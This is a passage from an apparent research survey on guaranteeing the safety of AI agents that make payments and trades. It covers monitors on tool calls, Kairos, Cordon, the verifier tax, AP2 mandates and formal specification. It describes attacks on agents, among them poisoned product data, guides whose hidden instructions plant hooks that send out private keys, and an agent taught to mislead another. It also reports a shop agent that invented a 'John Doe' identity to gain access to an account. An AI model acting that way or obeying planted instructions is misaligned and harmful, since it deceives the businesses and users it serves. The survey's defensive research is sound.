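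### Previewing a transaction

Because smart contract code and blockchain state are public, a wallet can run a transaction on the current state and show the result before the user signs. The preview runs the real contract code instead of relying on a mock service's invented replies. However, other people's transactions can change the state before the network executes this one.

Suppose a user wants to spend $1,000 on ether in the pool with 10 ether and $20,000. The preview shows 10 − 200,000 / 21,000, or about 0.476 ether. If someone else's $2,000 purchase goes first, the user gets only 0.395 ether, about 17 percent less. An attacker who sees the user's transaction waiting can deliberately make that purchase first, then sell the ether at the higher price, which traders call *front-running*.

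*WalletProbe* (2025) tested 39 browser extensions for cryptocurrency users. The ten that offered previews were all vulnerable to this change of order. The paper calls this an inherent limitation, since a preview can't include a transaction that nobody has sent yet.

The user can protect the purchase by adding a condition to the transaction, such as "at least 0.47 ether, or cancel". The contract checks the condition in the same transaction as the purchase, so no other transaction can intervene and the guarantee no longer depends on the preview. For browser agents, Jiang and colleagues could only narrow the gap between check and action. The guarantee covers only what the contract can measure, which includes the amount of ether but not whether the purchase was wise.

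Some contracts also behave differently in a preview than in the real transaction. *WalletProbe* found that two wallets, MetaMask and Rabby, set the gas price to zero in previews. A malicious contract can check for this value, give the user 100 tokens if it is zero, and take the user's assets otherwise. The researchers found 26 contracts deployed between January and November 2024 in which an outside call or a transfer depended on a value that a preview can get wrong. After they reported the problem, both wallets stopped showing previews for such transactions.

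### The market access rule and Knight Capital

US regulators were dealing with fast software in unpredictable markets before language models existed. In November 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, for brokers that send orders directly to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains that brokers need controls reasonably designed to block an order before it goes out if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, if its price or size looks wrong, or if it appears to be a duplicate. These controls restrict the broker's own actions and don't require forecasting prices.

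On 1 August 2012, the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a 45-minute software fault. Its order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The router still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the counter this function used to detect when an order was complete, and did not retest the function. New code in July 2012 reused the switch that had once activated the function, but a technician copied the code to only seven of the eight servers.

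When the market opened, 212 small customer orders activated the old function on the eighth server. Without its counter, it kept sending orders long after the customers had their shares. Knight made more than 4 million trades, which left it with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares bought and $3.15 billion in shares sold short. Engineers then removed the new code from the seven working servers, which spread the fault to them.

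Knight had checks against faulty orders, but most of them ran before the router, which then created the bad orders. A spending limit has the same weakness if payments can bypass it. Knight had also set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions collected, but had not connected it to the software that sent orders. Staff had to watch a screen that did not display the limits. If the positions grew at an even pace, they passed $2 million in less than a second, so no person could have reacted in time.

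An automatic limit would have restricted the size of Knight's positions, but not the loss on them. Knight lost about 7 percent of the $6.65 billion in positions it had built up. At the same rate, a $2 million position would have lost about $140,000, but that rate depended on that day's prices and on Knight's own trading. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10 percent while Knight accounted for more than half of all trading. A risk model that assumes the agent's own orders don't affect prices would have been wrong about those stocks.

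The rule also requires the chief executive to certify the controls every year. Five months before the failure, Knight's chief executive certified that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, but not that the controls worked. Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges, in what SEC (2013) called the agency's first enforcement action under the rule.

### Authorising an agent's payments

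A bank can enforce a spending limit without knowing whether the customer wanted a particular purchase. Shops and card companies also need some evidence that the customer wanted it, because an agent may buy something while its user is asleep. Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in 2025 to provide this evidence, and standards groups in the FIDO Alliance, an industry body, are now developing the protocol further.

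AP2 relies on *mandates*, which are digitally signed statements of what a user has authorised. An open mandate sets limits for a future purchase, and a closed mandate approves one particular purchase. If the user is absent, the process described in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* works like this:

1. The user approves open mandates on a screen that no language model controls. They might allow one pair of a certain shoe from a certain shop for at most $200.
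2. Later, the agent fills a cart and the shop signs it.
3. The agent signs closed mandates that contain a hash of the cart, a short fingerprint that prevents anyone from using the approval for a different cart.
4. The shop checks the items against the open mandate. The company that provides the payment credentials checks the amount and the recipient, and releases the credentials only if every limit holds.

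A mandate can also set a total budget for repeated purchases. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the new amount plus all earlier ones must not exceed the maximum, which is the same inequality as the invoice agent's daily limit. Because the designers assume that nobody can prevent attackers from manipulating agents, they require deterministic code to make all these checks, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the agent.

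It does depend on consistent implementation. The documentation defines the limit on a single payment as a whole number of cents, but its example sets a maximum of 100.50. If one program writes a limit in cents and another reads it in dollars, the limit is a hundred times too high. The checkers also need a shared record of what the agent has already spent. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) addresses replay, in which somebody reuses a mandate, and version 0.2 of AP2 added defences against it.

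Even when a mandate is checked perfectly, the agent can buy something the user did not want. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) identified 48 threats to AP2 and rated eight of them high-risk in at least one type of deployment. They found no complete public deployment to examine, so they built their own and demonstrated attacks that covered all eight. An attacker does not need to forge a signature if they can use false product data to get the agent to put the wrong item in the cart. For example, if the open mandate allows any running shoe under $200, a worthless pair for $199 passes every check. A narrower mandate prevents this but gives the agent less discretion.

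Card companies are working on similar records. EMVCo, which manages technical standards for payment cards, has published a draft framework for payments by agents. It would let the parties to a payment register and retrieve what the consumer authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). In PYMNTS's own research, 56 percent of consumers would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 37 percent would let it authorise payments. Visa and Mastercard are also working with the payments company Ant International on a shared way to identify agents, as Adams (2026) reports in *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce*. Knowing who runs an agent helps after a dispute but does not limit what the agent can spend.

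### AI agents in simulated markets

For trading agents, the missing part of the dynamics model is other traders, a growing number of whom may also be AI agents. Researchers have started to study how such agents behave in artificial markets. In *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), language models trade an asset over 20 rounds. The paper sets the asset's fundamental value at 14, so it can measure mispricing exactly, which is impossible in a real market. Its measure is the average squared difference between the price and 14. For example, prices of 14, 16 and 18 give (0 + 4 + 16) / 3, or about 6.7. Some markets contain copies of a single model and others a mixture of models, which shows whether mispricing depends on who else is trading.

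Larger simulations have reproduced several features of real markets. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, describes TwinMarket, a simulation with up to 1,000 investor agents. Extreme price changes were more common than a bell curve would predict, and calm and turbulent periods clustered. Optimism also spread from agent to agent until it produced bubbles. In *Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models* (2025), adding language-model traders reproduced a known anomaly that traditional simulated traders had not: the closer an asset was to its all-time high, the lower its later returns tended to be. Some models' reluctance to accept losses also varied with reference points such as the purchase price, so a risk estimate from one price history may not hold for another.

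The evidence on herding is mixed. One experiment in the survey found that agents with similar prompts traded in similar ways, which could make a market less stable. In Federal Reserve experiments, however, language-model agents herded less than human subjects and relied mostly on their own information. Agents can also learn to move prices. In another simulation, a trading program controlled a language model that posted on an artificial social network. The program learned to mislead a trader that followed the mood of the posts, which raised the program's profit by about 50 percent.

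Herding matters for certificates because limits on each agent do not restrict the agents' combined effect on the price. In the earlier example of a pool with 10 ether and 20,000 dollars, an agent that sells 0.1 ether alone receives $198, close to the $200 that the pool's price suggests. If 100 agents each sell 0.1 ether, one after another, the first still receives $198, but the last gets about $50. Even if 0.1 ether is the most each agent may sell, the last one loses about 75 percent, while a test with one agent would have shown a loss of 1 percent.

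Simulations can show that such crowds are possible, but not how often they form in real markets. The survey found no study that applied the standard measures of herding to live trading by AI agents or recorded coordination between different firms' agents in a live market.

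## Is it enough to restrict actions, or must outcomes be guaranteed?

The invoice agent's daily spending limit restricts its actions, while whether a supplier receives the money is an outcome that also depends on the bank. Some researchers think most of a company's requirements for an agent can be written as rules on tool calls. Others reply that the harm is in the consequences of calls, which no rule on a single call captures.

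A rule on calls can guarantee an outcome if something is known about the environment. Let R mean that the trace obeys the rule, A that certain assumptions about the environment hold, and O that the outcome is acceptable. The company then needs

R ∧ A ⇒ O.

If O is "the company sends out at most €5,000 today", the only assumption needed in A is that every payment passes through the monitor. If O is "the supplier gets paid" and R is "pay the account number from the portal", A must also include the assumptions that the portal lists the correct account number and that the bank carries out the payment. The disagreement is about how many harms a company can prevent with assumptions as modest as the one for the spending limit.

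### How many requirements fit rules on calls

The best evidence that rules on calls go a long way comes from Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*. They took the written policies for three benchmarks and asked of each requirement whether ordinary program code could enforce it. The answer was yes for 93 of 126 requirements, or 74 percent:

| Benchmark | The agent's work | Requirements | Enforceable |
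|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | Airline bookings | 51 | 42 |
| CAR-bench | Voice assistant in a car | 18 | 17 |
| MedAgentBench | Medical records | 57 | 34 |

Simple checks were enough for 95 percent of the enforceable requirements. Most of these checks compare a call's arguments with known data, for example to confirm that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. Others require the user's confirmation or a reply with fixed wording. Only five requirements, all in the medical policy, needed rules about the order of calls or the flow of information.

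The medical benchmark had no safety policy of its own, so the researchers had language models generate one. For the two policies that came with their benchmarks, the enforceable share was higher, at 59 of 69 requirements. But ten of the 34 medical requirements were counted as enforceable even though enforcing them took expertise that the researchers lacked, such as knowing the right dosage units for each drug.

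These checks can also use the operator's own data, such as an airline's record of whether a passenger has already flown. The invoice company cannot see the bank's ledger, so the enforceable share may be lower for agents that work mainly with other companies' systems.

The 74 percent also covers only precisely written requirements. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks for the safety and security of agents and found that 85 percent stated no verifiable requirement. This includes 61 percent that gave the agent no safety instructions and 24 percent that gave only goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the word. In one benchmark, agents are supposed to refuse to forge a passport, although nothing in their instructions tells them to. No one knows what share of these unwritten expectations a program could enforce.

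### The other 26 percent

The 33 requirements that code could not enforce, 23 of them from the medical policy, mostly concern conversation and judgement. Some are about tone, such as the requirement that the medical assistant remain neutral and avoid offering medical opinions. Others forbid invented information, which can be costly even if the agent never calls a tool. Air Canada had to pay a customer its chatbot had misled, and a rule on tool calls would not have covered what the chatbot wrote.

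A third group prescribes a procedure, such as asking for the customer's details before the details of the trip. The rest depend on common sense. The airline's agent may not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, but a program cannot easily determine what counts as asking. Hong and colleagues point out that the airline could block compensation until the customer types the exact word "compensation". That rule is enforceable, but it would block compensation for a customer who writes only "I want my money back".

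The study examined whether code can enforce a rule, but it did not measure how often calls permitted by the rule lead to harm.

### When a harmful history looks harmless

Chen, Dong and colleagues give the opposing argument a precise form in their paper on Cordon, the system that holds back an agent's effects until a whole task has passed review. Let H be the full history of a task, including everything the agent read, did and caused. A monitor M sees only part of it, written π_M(H). Two histories H and H′ are *indistinguishable* to M if

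π_M(H) = π_M(H′).

The monitor has the same information in both cases, so it has no basis for treating them differently. If H is harmful and H′ is harmless, it must either let H through or block H′.

Suppose an agent reads a server's log and sends the engineers this summary: "Logins have failed since the change to bluebird-7." Bluebird-7 could be the name of a software release, or it could be the new administrator password, which the log happened to contain. The message is the same in both cases, so a monitor that checks only outgoing messages cannot protect the password without also blocking a useful report.

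Blocking at random does not help. If the monitor blocks such messages with probability q, it stops a fraction q of the harmless ones and misses a fraction 1 − q of the leaks, so the two error rates always add up to 100 percent.

Most monitors have some useful information, and in *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) works out the best they can do with it. For each share of violations that a company is willing to miss, the monitor must block at least a certain share of harmless actions. Ray derives this minimum from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard theorem about statistical tests. No combination of judges can do better with the same information.

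Suppose 80 percent of leaks contain a string that looks like a password, but so do 10 percent of harmless messages. If the monitor sees nothing else, these are its best options:

| What the monitor blocks | Leaks missed | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 0% |
| Messages with a suspicious string | 20% | 10% |
| Those, plus a random three quarters of the rest | 5% | 77.5% |
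| Everything | 0% | 100% |

A monitor can improve on this only with more information. Cordon records which results each summary derives from, so it can distinguish a message based on a secret from one based on a release note. It still applies rules to the agent's actions, but it applies them to the whole task instead of one message. The argument therefore applies to monitors that check one message at a time, not to rules on actions in general.

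A rule that checks only the trace of an agent's calls and the replies can't distinguish a safe outcome from a harmful one when the difference lies outside the trace. For example, if a fraudster changes the account number on a supplier's portal, the agent's calls and the replies can be identical to those in an honest payment. The company then needs another source of information, such as a phone call to the supplier, or it has to assume that the portal is right.

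### When the evidence comes later

Sometimes a monitor must allow or block a call before the evidence needed to judge it appears in the trace. *Kairos* (Hempel, Loose et al., 2026) describes an agent that follows an online guide to set up a software project. The guide tells it to install a hook, a small script that runs whenever the agent saves a new version of the code. Legitimate guides also include hooks, so blocking every hook would break legitimate projects. An attacker's hook can be recognized only when it runs and tries to send out the user's private key.

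Kairos writes the hook to a private copy of the files and lets the agent continue. When the hook tries to send the key, a fixed policy refuses the request. A language model then reviews the hook, taking the refused request into account, and discards the hook.

Hempel and colleagues used AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks through hidden instructions, to measure the value of waiting for more evidence before deciding on an action. Kairos reduced the attack success rate from 47.0 to 2.7 percent, and the agent completed 85.1 percent of harmless tasks. A strict version immediately refused any action it could not confirm the policy allowed. It was about as secure, but the agent completed only 42.7 percent of harmless tasks because the monitor could not wait.

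If the agent needs the reply to a request before it can continue, Kairos has to decide at once instead of waiting. The language model that judges the delayed actions can also be wrong, so the 2.7 percent is a test result, not an upper bound on the risk.

### The verifier tax

Even a monitor that recognises every violation may leave the agent unable to finish its work. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, tested this with 50 airline tasks and 115 shop tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench. They used two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, in three set-ups:

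- The model calls tools directly.
- The model plans, acts and then checks its own proposed action in a separate step, as a *verifier*.
- The verifier also receives the company's safety rules.

After a rejection, the agent could revise its proposal. If the verifier rejected three proposals in a row, the software carried out the last one anyway. With three runs of each task, there were 2,970 runs in total.

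In one setting, the verifier rejected 94.1 percent of the proposals that broke a rule, but the safe success rate stayed below 5 percent in most settings. Sah and colleagues conclude that verifiers can identify violations but that agents rarely find a permitted alternative. Agents with a verifier also processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text, an overhead they call the "verifier tax".

The detailed results do not show that blocking made agents less useful. The table compares direct tool calls with the verifier that had the safety rules, as percentages of runs:

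| Model and tasks | Safe success: direct | Safe success: verifier | All successes: direct | All successes: verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0 | 0.0 | 22.7 | 23.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 0.0 | 0.6 | 21.2 | 21.5 |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7 | 4.7 | 28.7 | 25.3 |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 2.6 | 2.9 | 4.9 | 5.5 |

Safe success was already close to zero without a verifier. With one, it rose slightly in three settings and stayed at zero in the fourth. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless lists the finding as evidence that enforcement reduces safe success. It rates the certainty of that claim as "very low" because it is based on a single study of one benchmark.

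The verifier also prevented few unsafe successes. On GPT-OSS-20B's shop tasks, where the 94.1 percent figure comes from, the share of runs that succeeded by breaking a rule fell only from 21.2 to 20.9 percent. The forced third proposal explains little of this, because only 28 runs reached it.

Invented identities accounted for over 93 percent of this model's safety failures in the shop. In one run, a customer hesitated to share personal details, so the agent searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The shop's software accepted this and gave the agent access to an account. The verifier's instructions required it to approve every search for a customer's identity, so it had to allow searches that used invented data.

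A rule could close this gap by requiring every name, postcode and customer number in a tool call to appear in the customer's messages or an earlier tool result. Most of the violations in Sah and colleagues' study therefore point to a missing rule rather than to harm that rules cannot prevent. The researchers propose a similar check but did not test it. The check might still leave the task unfinished, because the agent would have to persuade the customer to identify themselves.

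### Stronger models and stricter checks

Blocking can make agents more successful when the check is exact and the model is capable enough to use the feedback. In Hong and colleagues' tests, checks in ordinary code raised GPT-4o's success on airline tasks from 36 to 48 percent and GPT-5's from 68 to 70 percent. Both gains could be due to chance, but neither model's success rate fell. Because the checks prevented every violation they covered, GPT-5's 70 percent is also its safe success rate for those rules. These results are only loosely comparable with Sah and colleagues' because the two studies counted different violations.

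Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, found a larger effect and explained it. When the airline benchmark's cancellation tool carries out a forbidden cancellation, the database is wrong and the agent has failed the task, but no error message appears. If a check blocks the cancellation, the agent can still complete the task correctly.

Four such checks raised GPT-4o mini's success rate from 29.6 to 42.0 percent, and a second set of runs reproduced the gain. Tasks in which a check blocked at least one call accounted for 25 of the 31 additional successes in the first set. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2 to 71.6 percent, but Reddy and colleagues did not repeat that test. The checks added little in a shop whose own tools already rejected forbidden calls. One check was right every time it blocked a call, while another was right only 5 percent of the time.

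Verified plans are another way to keep agents useful, and Soteria, which combines them with a monitor, raised safe success rates on all three benchmarks. In a separate comparison by He and colleagues on the airline tasks, Gemini 3 Flash with verified plans but no monitor completed 62 percent of the tasks, 38 percent without a violation. With the monitor it again completed 62 percent, all without a violation, so blocking did not lower the completion rate. The plans restore usefulness where the work follows a known procedure, but the evidence for longer and less predictable work is weaker, since Claude Opus 4.6 completed fewer of the long Toolathlon tasks with Soteria than without it.

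Some loss of usefulness comes from the design of the monitor. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) distinguishes what an agent attempts from what it does. Suppose the rule is "never request an unapproved payment", and the monitor blocks one such request. A monitor that evaluates attempts will still treat the rule as broken forever and may refuse every later payment, including approved ones. A better monitor keeps the attempt on record for auditors but evaluates the next request against the payments that went through and the approvals in force. Clearing all records after each rejection would be dangerous, because it might erase the fact that someone had withdrawn an approval.

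### What would settle the disagreement

An experiment could separate the explanations for the verifier tax by giving weak and strong models the same tasks, with either a language model or ordinary code as the verifier, and with or without a verified plan. The agents would have to run with each monitor in place. Ray shows that recordings of unmonitored agents cannot reliably predict the results, because a blocked agent then proposes different actions.

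Benchmarks cannot show which harms are common in practice. For that, researchers would need records of real incidents, sorted by whether a rule on calls would have prevented the harm. For the accounts department, the categories might look like this:

| What would have prevented the harm | Example |
|---|---|
| A rule on a single call | A payment of €50,000 when the limit is €5,000 |
| A rule on the whole trace | A password that reaches a message through a summary |
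| Information from outside the trace | A payment to a fraudster who changed the portal |
| A limit on what the agent writes | A promise to a supplier that the company cannot keep |

A large share of incidents in the first two rows would favour restricting actions, while a large share in the third would mean companies need guarantees from banks and other providers, or better knowledge of the environment. Current learned world models are a doubtful source of that knowledge, because in SafeWebWorld they often made plausible predictions that left out the evidence needed for a safe decision.

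A few incidents can cause most of the damage, so counting incidents is not enough. If rules would have prevented 99 duplicate payments of €100 but missed one fraud of €500,000, they would have stopped 99 percent of the incidents but only about 2 percent of the losses.

Hindsight is another problem, because after any fraud it is easy to write a rule against paying that particular account. The people who sort the incidents should consider only general rules that use information available before the call, and test each rule on ordinary work to see how many harmless actions it would block. They also need logs of blocked calls, because companies that already enforce good rules will mostly report the harms those rules missed, which would make rules on calls look less effective than they are.

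## Does the specification or model match the real system?

A monitor can enforce all its rules and still fail to protect the company, because it enforces a formal version of each rule and relies on a written description of the bank, and either can be wrong. Dantas and colleagues warn of false assurance, in which a checker finds no violation in an unsafe plan because someone gave it the wrong formula. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a formal model at least makes such assumptions explicit. The disagreement is about how often such descriptions are wrong and whether anyone would notice.

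A description can be wrong in three ways. The formal rule may differ from what the company meant, the tool contract may differ from what the bank's service does today, and the service may change later.

### Translating requirements into formal language

In their August 2026 survey, Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck. They report that on one benchmark, only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of language models' translations into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, had the right meaning. In PDDL, a *domain file* lists the possible actions with their preconditions and effects, and a *problem file* gives the starting situation and the goal.

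The two percentages come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), and each is the score of a single 2024 model. GPT-4o got 24.8 percent of the problems right, and Google's Gemma 2 27B, after extra training on the task, got 34.2 percent. The problems involved stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. Of GPT-4o's files, 96.1 percent followed the grammar and 94.4 percent had a solution, but most described a different problem from the one in the text. A significant share of the errors came from ignoring the domain file, for example by adding object types that the domain file did not use.

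The models did not have to write the domain file, which is the dynamics model, so the scores don't measure whether a language model can work out how an environment behaves.

Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, tested newer models on about 60 of the benchmark's problems and let each model correct its file up to twice. The table gives the percentage of files with the right meaning:

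| Model | No example in the prompt | One worked example |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 26.7 | 41.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.2 | 98.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100 | 100 |

The 2024 figures are therefore out of date for these puzzles. However, a perfect score on 60 problems is still consistent with a true error rate as high as about 5 percent, at 95 percent confidence, and a company's payment rules are less regular than block-stacking puzzles. On problems with quantities and durations, Opus reproduced the reference file at most 25 percent of the time. Other files can also be correct, so this match rate doesn't measure accuracy, which remains unknown.

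When a request is written in everyday language, an LLM can produce a formal goal for it even if the available formal terms cannot express it. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, collected 90 goals from colleagues, most of whom had never used PDDL. Half of the goals could not be expressed with the domain files provided. Six models from 2025 handled 92 to 96 percent of the goals correctly. Together they wrote a formal goal for an inexpressible request 18 times and rejected an expressible one 9 times. A company that asks for a rule against "unusual" payments could likewise receive a formula that looks valid but doesn't mean what the company intended.

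Specifications for programs are harder. In *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026), models wrote preconditions and postconditions for 581 programming problems. Suppose the task is to find the first place where a number occurs in a sorted list. A postcondition that only requires the number to be at the reported place is too weak, because it also accepts later copies. A precondition that forbids repeated numbers is too strict, because it rejects valid lists. Agarwal and colleagues tested each specification on inputs and answers known to be right or wrong. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed on 77.8 percent of the tasks, and other leading models passed on 51 to 58 percent. A language model acting as judge missed 26 percent of the failures that these tests caught.

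A proof can succeed because the specification is wrong. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had models write specifications from a written requirement and a program that might be faulty. If the program is faulty, a faithful specification should make the proof fail. But the models sometimes wrote a specification too weak to expose the bug, or copied the bug into it, and the faulty program passed.

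An impossible assumption has the same effect. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from *FaithformBench* (2026), where a model had to formalise the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model declared x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible premise, so a proof checker would accept the false claim.

### Translating company policies

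*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) used a language model to extract rules for tool calls from the airline and shop policies in τ²-Bench. 37 percent of the candidate airline rules and 13 percent of the candidate shop rules could not work as written. For example, "authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked every tool, including the two needed to log in, until the user had logged in.

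Checks against the list of tools and their arguments found these defects without a solver or another language model. Another check applies the rules to recorded runs of an agent without a guard. During development, it exposed a rule that would have refused 95.9 percent of the relevant calls in successful runs. With the repaired rules, the share of state-changing calls that broke policy fell from 66.3 to 2.6 percent for the airline and from 30.8 to 6.9 percent for the shop. Violations were counted against a separate encoding of each policy, so these figures also reflect some errors in translating the policies.

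A rule can run without problems and still have the wrong meaning. *Back-translation* is a way to find such errors. A language model that sees only the formal rule translates it back into plain language, and comparing the result with the original sentence shows whether the meaning changed. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) combines this with a numbered list of requirements to help show whether any are missing. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026), back-translation found 26 of 31 errors. In the five it missed, the rule had lost a condition or named the wrong object but stayed close to the original wording. For example, if "pay the account that the portal lists for this supplier" became "pay an account that the portal lists", the agent could pay one supplier's money to another.

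People miss such errors too. Although He et al. checked Soteria's rules by hand, clause by clause, they still had to correct some rules and add others while auditing the results. Examining what agents do under a set of rules can therefore reveal mistakes that people miss when they read the rules.

Sometimes the translation is accurate but the policy is wrong. In one of Yu, Kim and Choi's banking tests, the agent could pay only recipients whom the user had named or who appeared in the account's history. No attack got money to the attacker's account. But in 8 of 288 attacked runs, the attacker asked for a payment to an earlier recipient and the agent sent it, which the policy allows. The same rule blocked payment of a genuine bill because the account number appeared only in the bill. Better translation can't fix these problems, because someone has to decide which payments the company wants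 to allow.

### Inferring a closed service's behaviour

A language model asked to describe a real system may describe the textbook version instead. Tolmach and Klaus report that researchers asked Claude for a formal model of how the database Etcd keeps its copies in agreement. Claude returned essentially the model from the paper that introduced the method, which had little to do with Etcd's own code. Formal models written by leading language models scored close to 100 percent for syntax but about 46 percent for agreement with the code they described.

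A company cannot read its bank's code, but it can send requests and study the replies. In 1987 the computer scientist Dana Angluin published an algorithm that builds a model this way. Take a login service that locks an account after two wrong passwords in a row. The tester knows only the two possible inputs, a right password (R) and a wrong one (W), and can start each experiment with a fresh account. A common variant of the algorithm proceeds like this:

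1. The tester tries each input on a fresh account. R gets "welcome" and W gets "wrong password". After a single R or W, both inputs still get the same replies, so the algorithm proposes a model with one state.
2. The tester compares this model with the service on longer sequences. After W, W, R, the model predicts "welcome", but the service replies "locked".
3. The algorithm takes the last two inputs of that sequence, W then R, as a new experiment and runs it after each history:

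| Earlier inputs | Reply to R | Reply to W | Last reply to W, then R |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | welcome | wrong password | welcome |
| W | welcome | wrong password | locked |
| W, W | locked | locked | locked |

4. The three rows differ, so the service has at least three states: no recent failure, one failure and locked. Any further input leads to one of these rows again. For example, W followed by R gives the first row, because a successful login resets the count. The algorithm now proposes a model with three states.

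Angluin assumed a teacher who could confirm a model was right or supply a counterexample. A bank has no such teacher, so testers have to search for counterexamples themselves, which is called *conformance testing*. In the 1970s M. P. Vasilevskii and Tsun Chow showed how a finite set of tests can prove a model correct if the number of hidden states has a known limit.

Suppose the model has n states and the service has at most k more. The tester brings the service to each state of the model, tries every sequence of up to k + 1 inputs, and finishes with an experiment that tells the model's states apart. For the login service, "W, then R" tells all three apart. With m possible inputs, this takes

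n × (1 + m + m² + … + mᵏ⁺¹)

tests. If the service passes them all, it matches the model on every sequence of inputs, however long. But the number of tests grows exponentially with k:

| Extra states allowed | Tests with 2 inputs | Tests with 20 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 63 |
| 1 | 21 | 1,263 |
| 5 | 381 | about 202 million |
| 10 | 12,285 | about 647 trillion |

The limit on extra states matters because software can have states that are reached only after a long sequence of inputs. If a locked account reopened after ten more attempts, the service would have nine more states than the model. The 381 tests for five extra states would all pass even though the model was wrong.

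The method has found flaws in real software. In 2015 Joeri de Ruiter and Erik Poll inferred models of several implementations of TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, and found new security flaws in three of them. In Java's implementation, a session could skip the step that turns on encryption and still carry data. In 2014 Georg Chalupar and colleagues inferred models of card readers for online banking, using a Lego robot to press the buttons. The models revealed a known vulnerability in one reader and confirmed that an updated version no longer had it.

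The method suits protocols because they use few types of message and testers can restart them at will. It is harder to apply to the invoice agent's bank because testers have to sort payment amounts into classes, and a class that is too broad can hide the amount at which the bank starts to review payments. Locks that expire after an hour and payments by other customers also break the assumption that the same inputs always produce the same replies. The bank may offer a test environment that the company can reset, but then the result applies to that environment rather than the live system.

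The company can narrow the task to the behaviour its proof depends on. For example, if the proof relies on the bank recognising repeated idempotency keys, the tester can try only sequences of new and repeated keys.

### When the service changes

Even a perfect model describes the service only as it was during the tests. In the eleven-week study by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 7 of 59 tools changed their responses while their version numbers stayed the same. If tools kept changing independently at that rate, about 45 percent would change within a year. A task that depends on three tools would have about a 32 percent chance of at least one changing within eleven weeks, though not every change would affect the proof.

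Version numbers give some warning of breaking changes, but studies disagree about how much. In 2014 Steven Raemaekers and colleagues found that about a third of releases in the main repository of Java libraries contained a change that could break other programs. By convention such changes belong in major releases, but they were just as common in minor ones. A 2022 replication by Lina Ochoa and colleagues found that 83.4 percent of upgrades followed the convention, and that breaking changes affected only 7.9 percent of the programs that used the libraries. A company can avoid these changes by continuing to use an old library, but it can't keep the bank's old server running.

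The company can instead check its assumptions while the agent works:

1. Before the day's payments, the software compares the bank's machine-readable interface description with a saved copy.
2. It repeats some harmless requests with known answers, to catch changes that the description does not reveal.
3. Before each call, it checks that the balance and account number are recent.
4. After each call, it compares the reply with the tool contract, as Soteria does, and stops the agent if they disagree.

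Suppose a proof shows that the agent is safe as long as an assumption holds. If a check always detects when the assumption fails and stops the agent before it relies on that assumption, the agent only works while the assumption is true. Stopping breaks none of the company's three safety rules, so the agent stays safe and no one has to prove that the service never changes.

The last check cannot prevent damage from the call that triggers it, but that damage can still be limited. If the bank caps each payment at €500 and a wrong reply always reveals the fault, the agent can lose at most €500 before it stops.

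### Adding up the assumptions

A proof usually depends on several assumptions at once. If assumption i fails with probability at most εᵢ, then

Pr(at least one fails) ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ.

The sum counts a month in which two assumptions fail twice, so it can overstate the risk but never understate it. The assumptions don't have to be independent. For the invoice agent, a month's budget might look like this:

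| Assumption | Chance that it is false |
|---|---|
| The formal rules express what the company meant | 2% |
| The portal lists the right account numbers | 1% |
| The tool contracts match the bank's service at the start of the month | 1% |
| No harmful change to the service goes unnoticed | 3% |
| **Upper limit for the whole** | **7%** |

The proof's conclusion then holds for the month with at least 93 percent probability. If run-time checks caught nine in ten harmful changes in time, the last 3 percent would fall to 0.3 percent and the total to 4.3 percent. The bound is only as reliable as the estimates in it, and the first estimate is the hardest to make because no log records what the company meant.

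*Assume-guarantee reasoning* is a way to track how assumptions depend on each other. Each component has a contract that guarantees a result if an assumption holds. Engineers verify each component separately, then show that one component's guarantee satisfies the next one's assumption. For example, if the portal is right, the account lookup guarantees that the account number belongs to the supplier. If it does, and the bank carries out the order, the payment step guarantees that the supplier receives the money.

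Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose such a chain for all agents based on language models. Their example is a robot that brings water to residents of a care home:

- The *user layer* checks the plan against the user's intent and the rules before the robot observes anything. It rejects a plan to enter rooms during rest hours.
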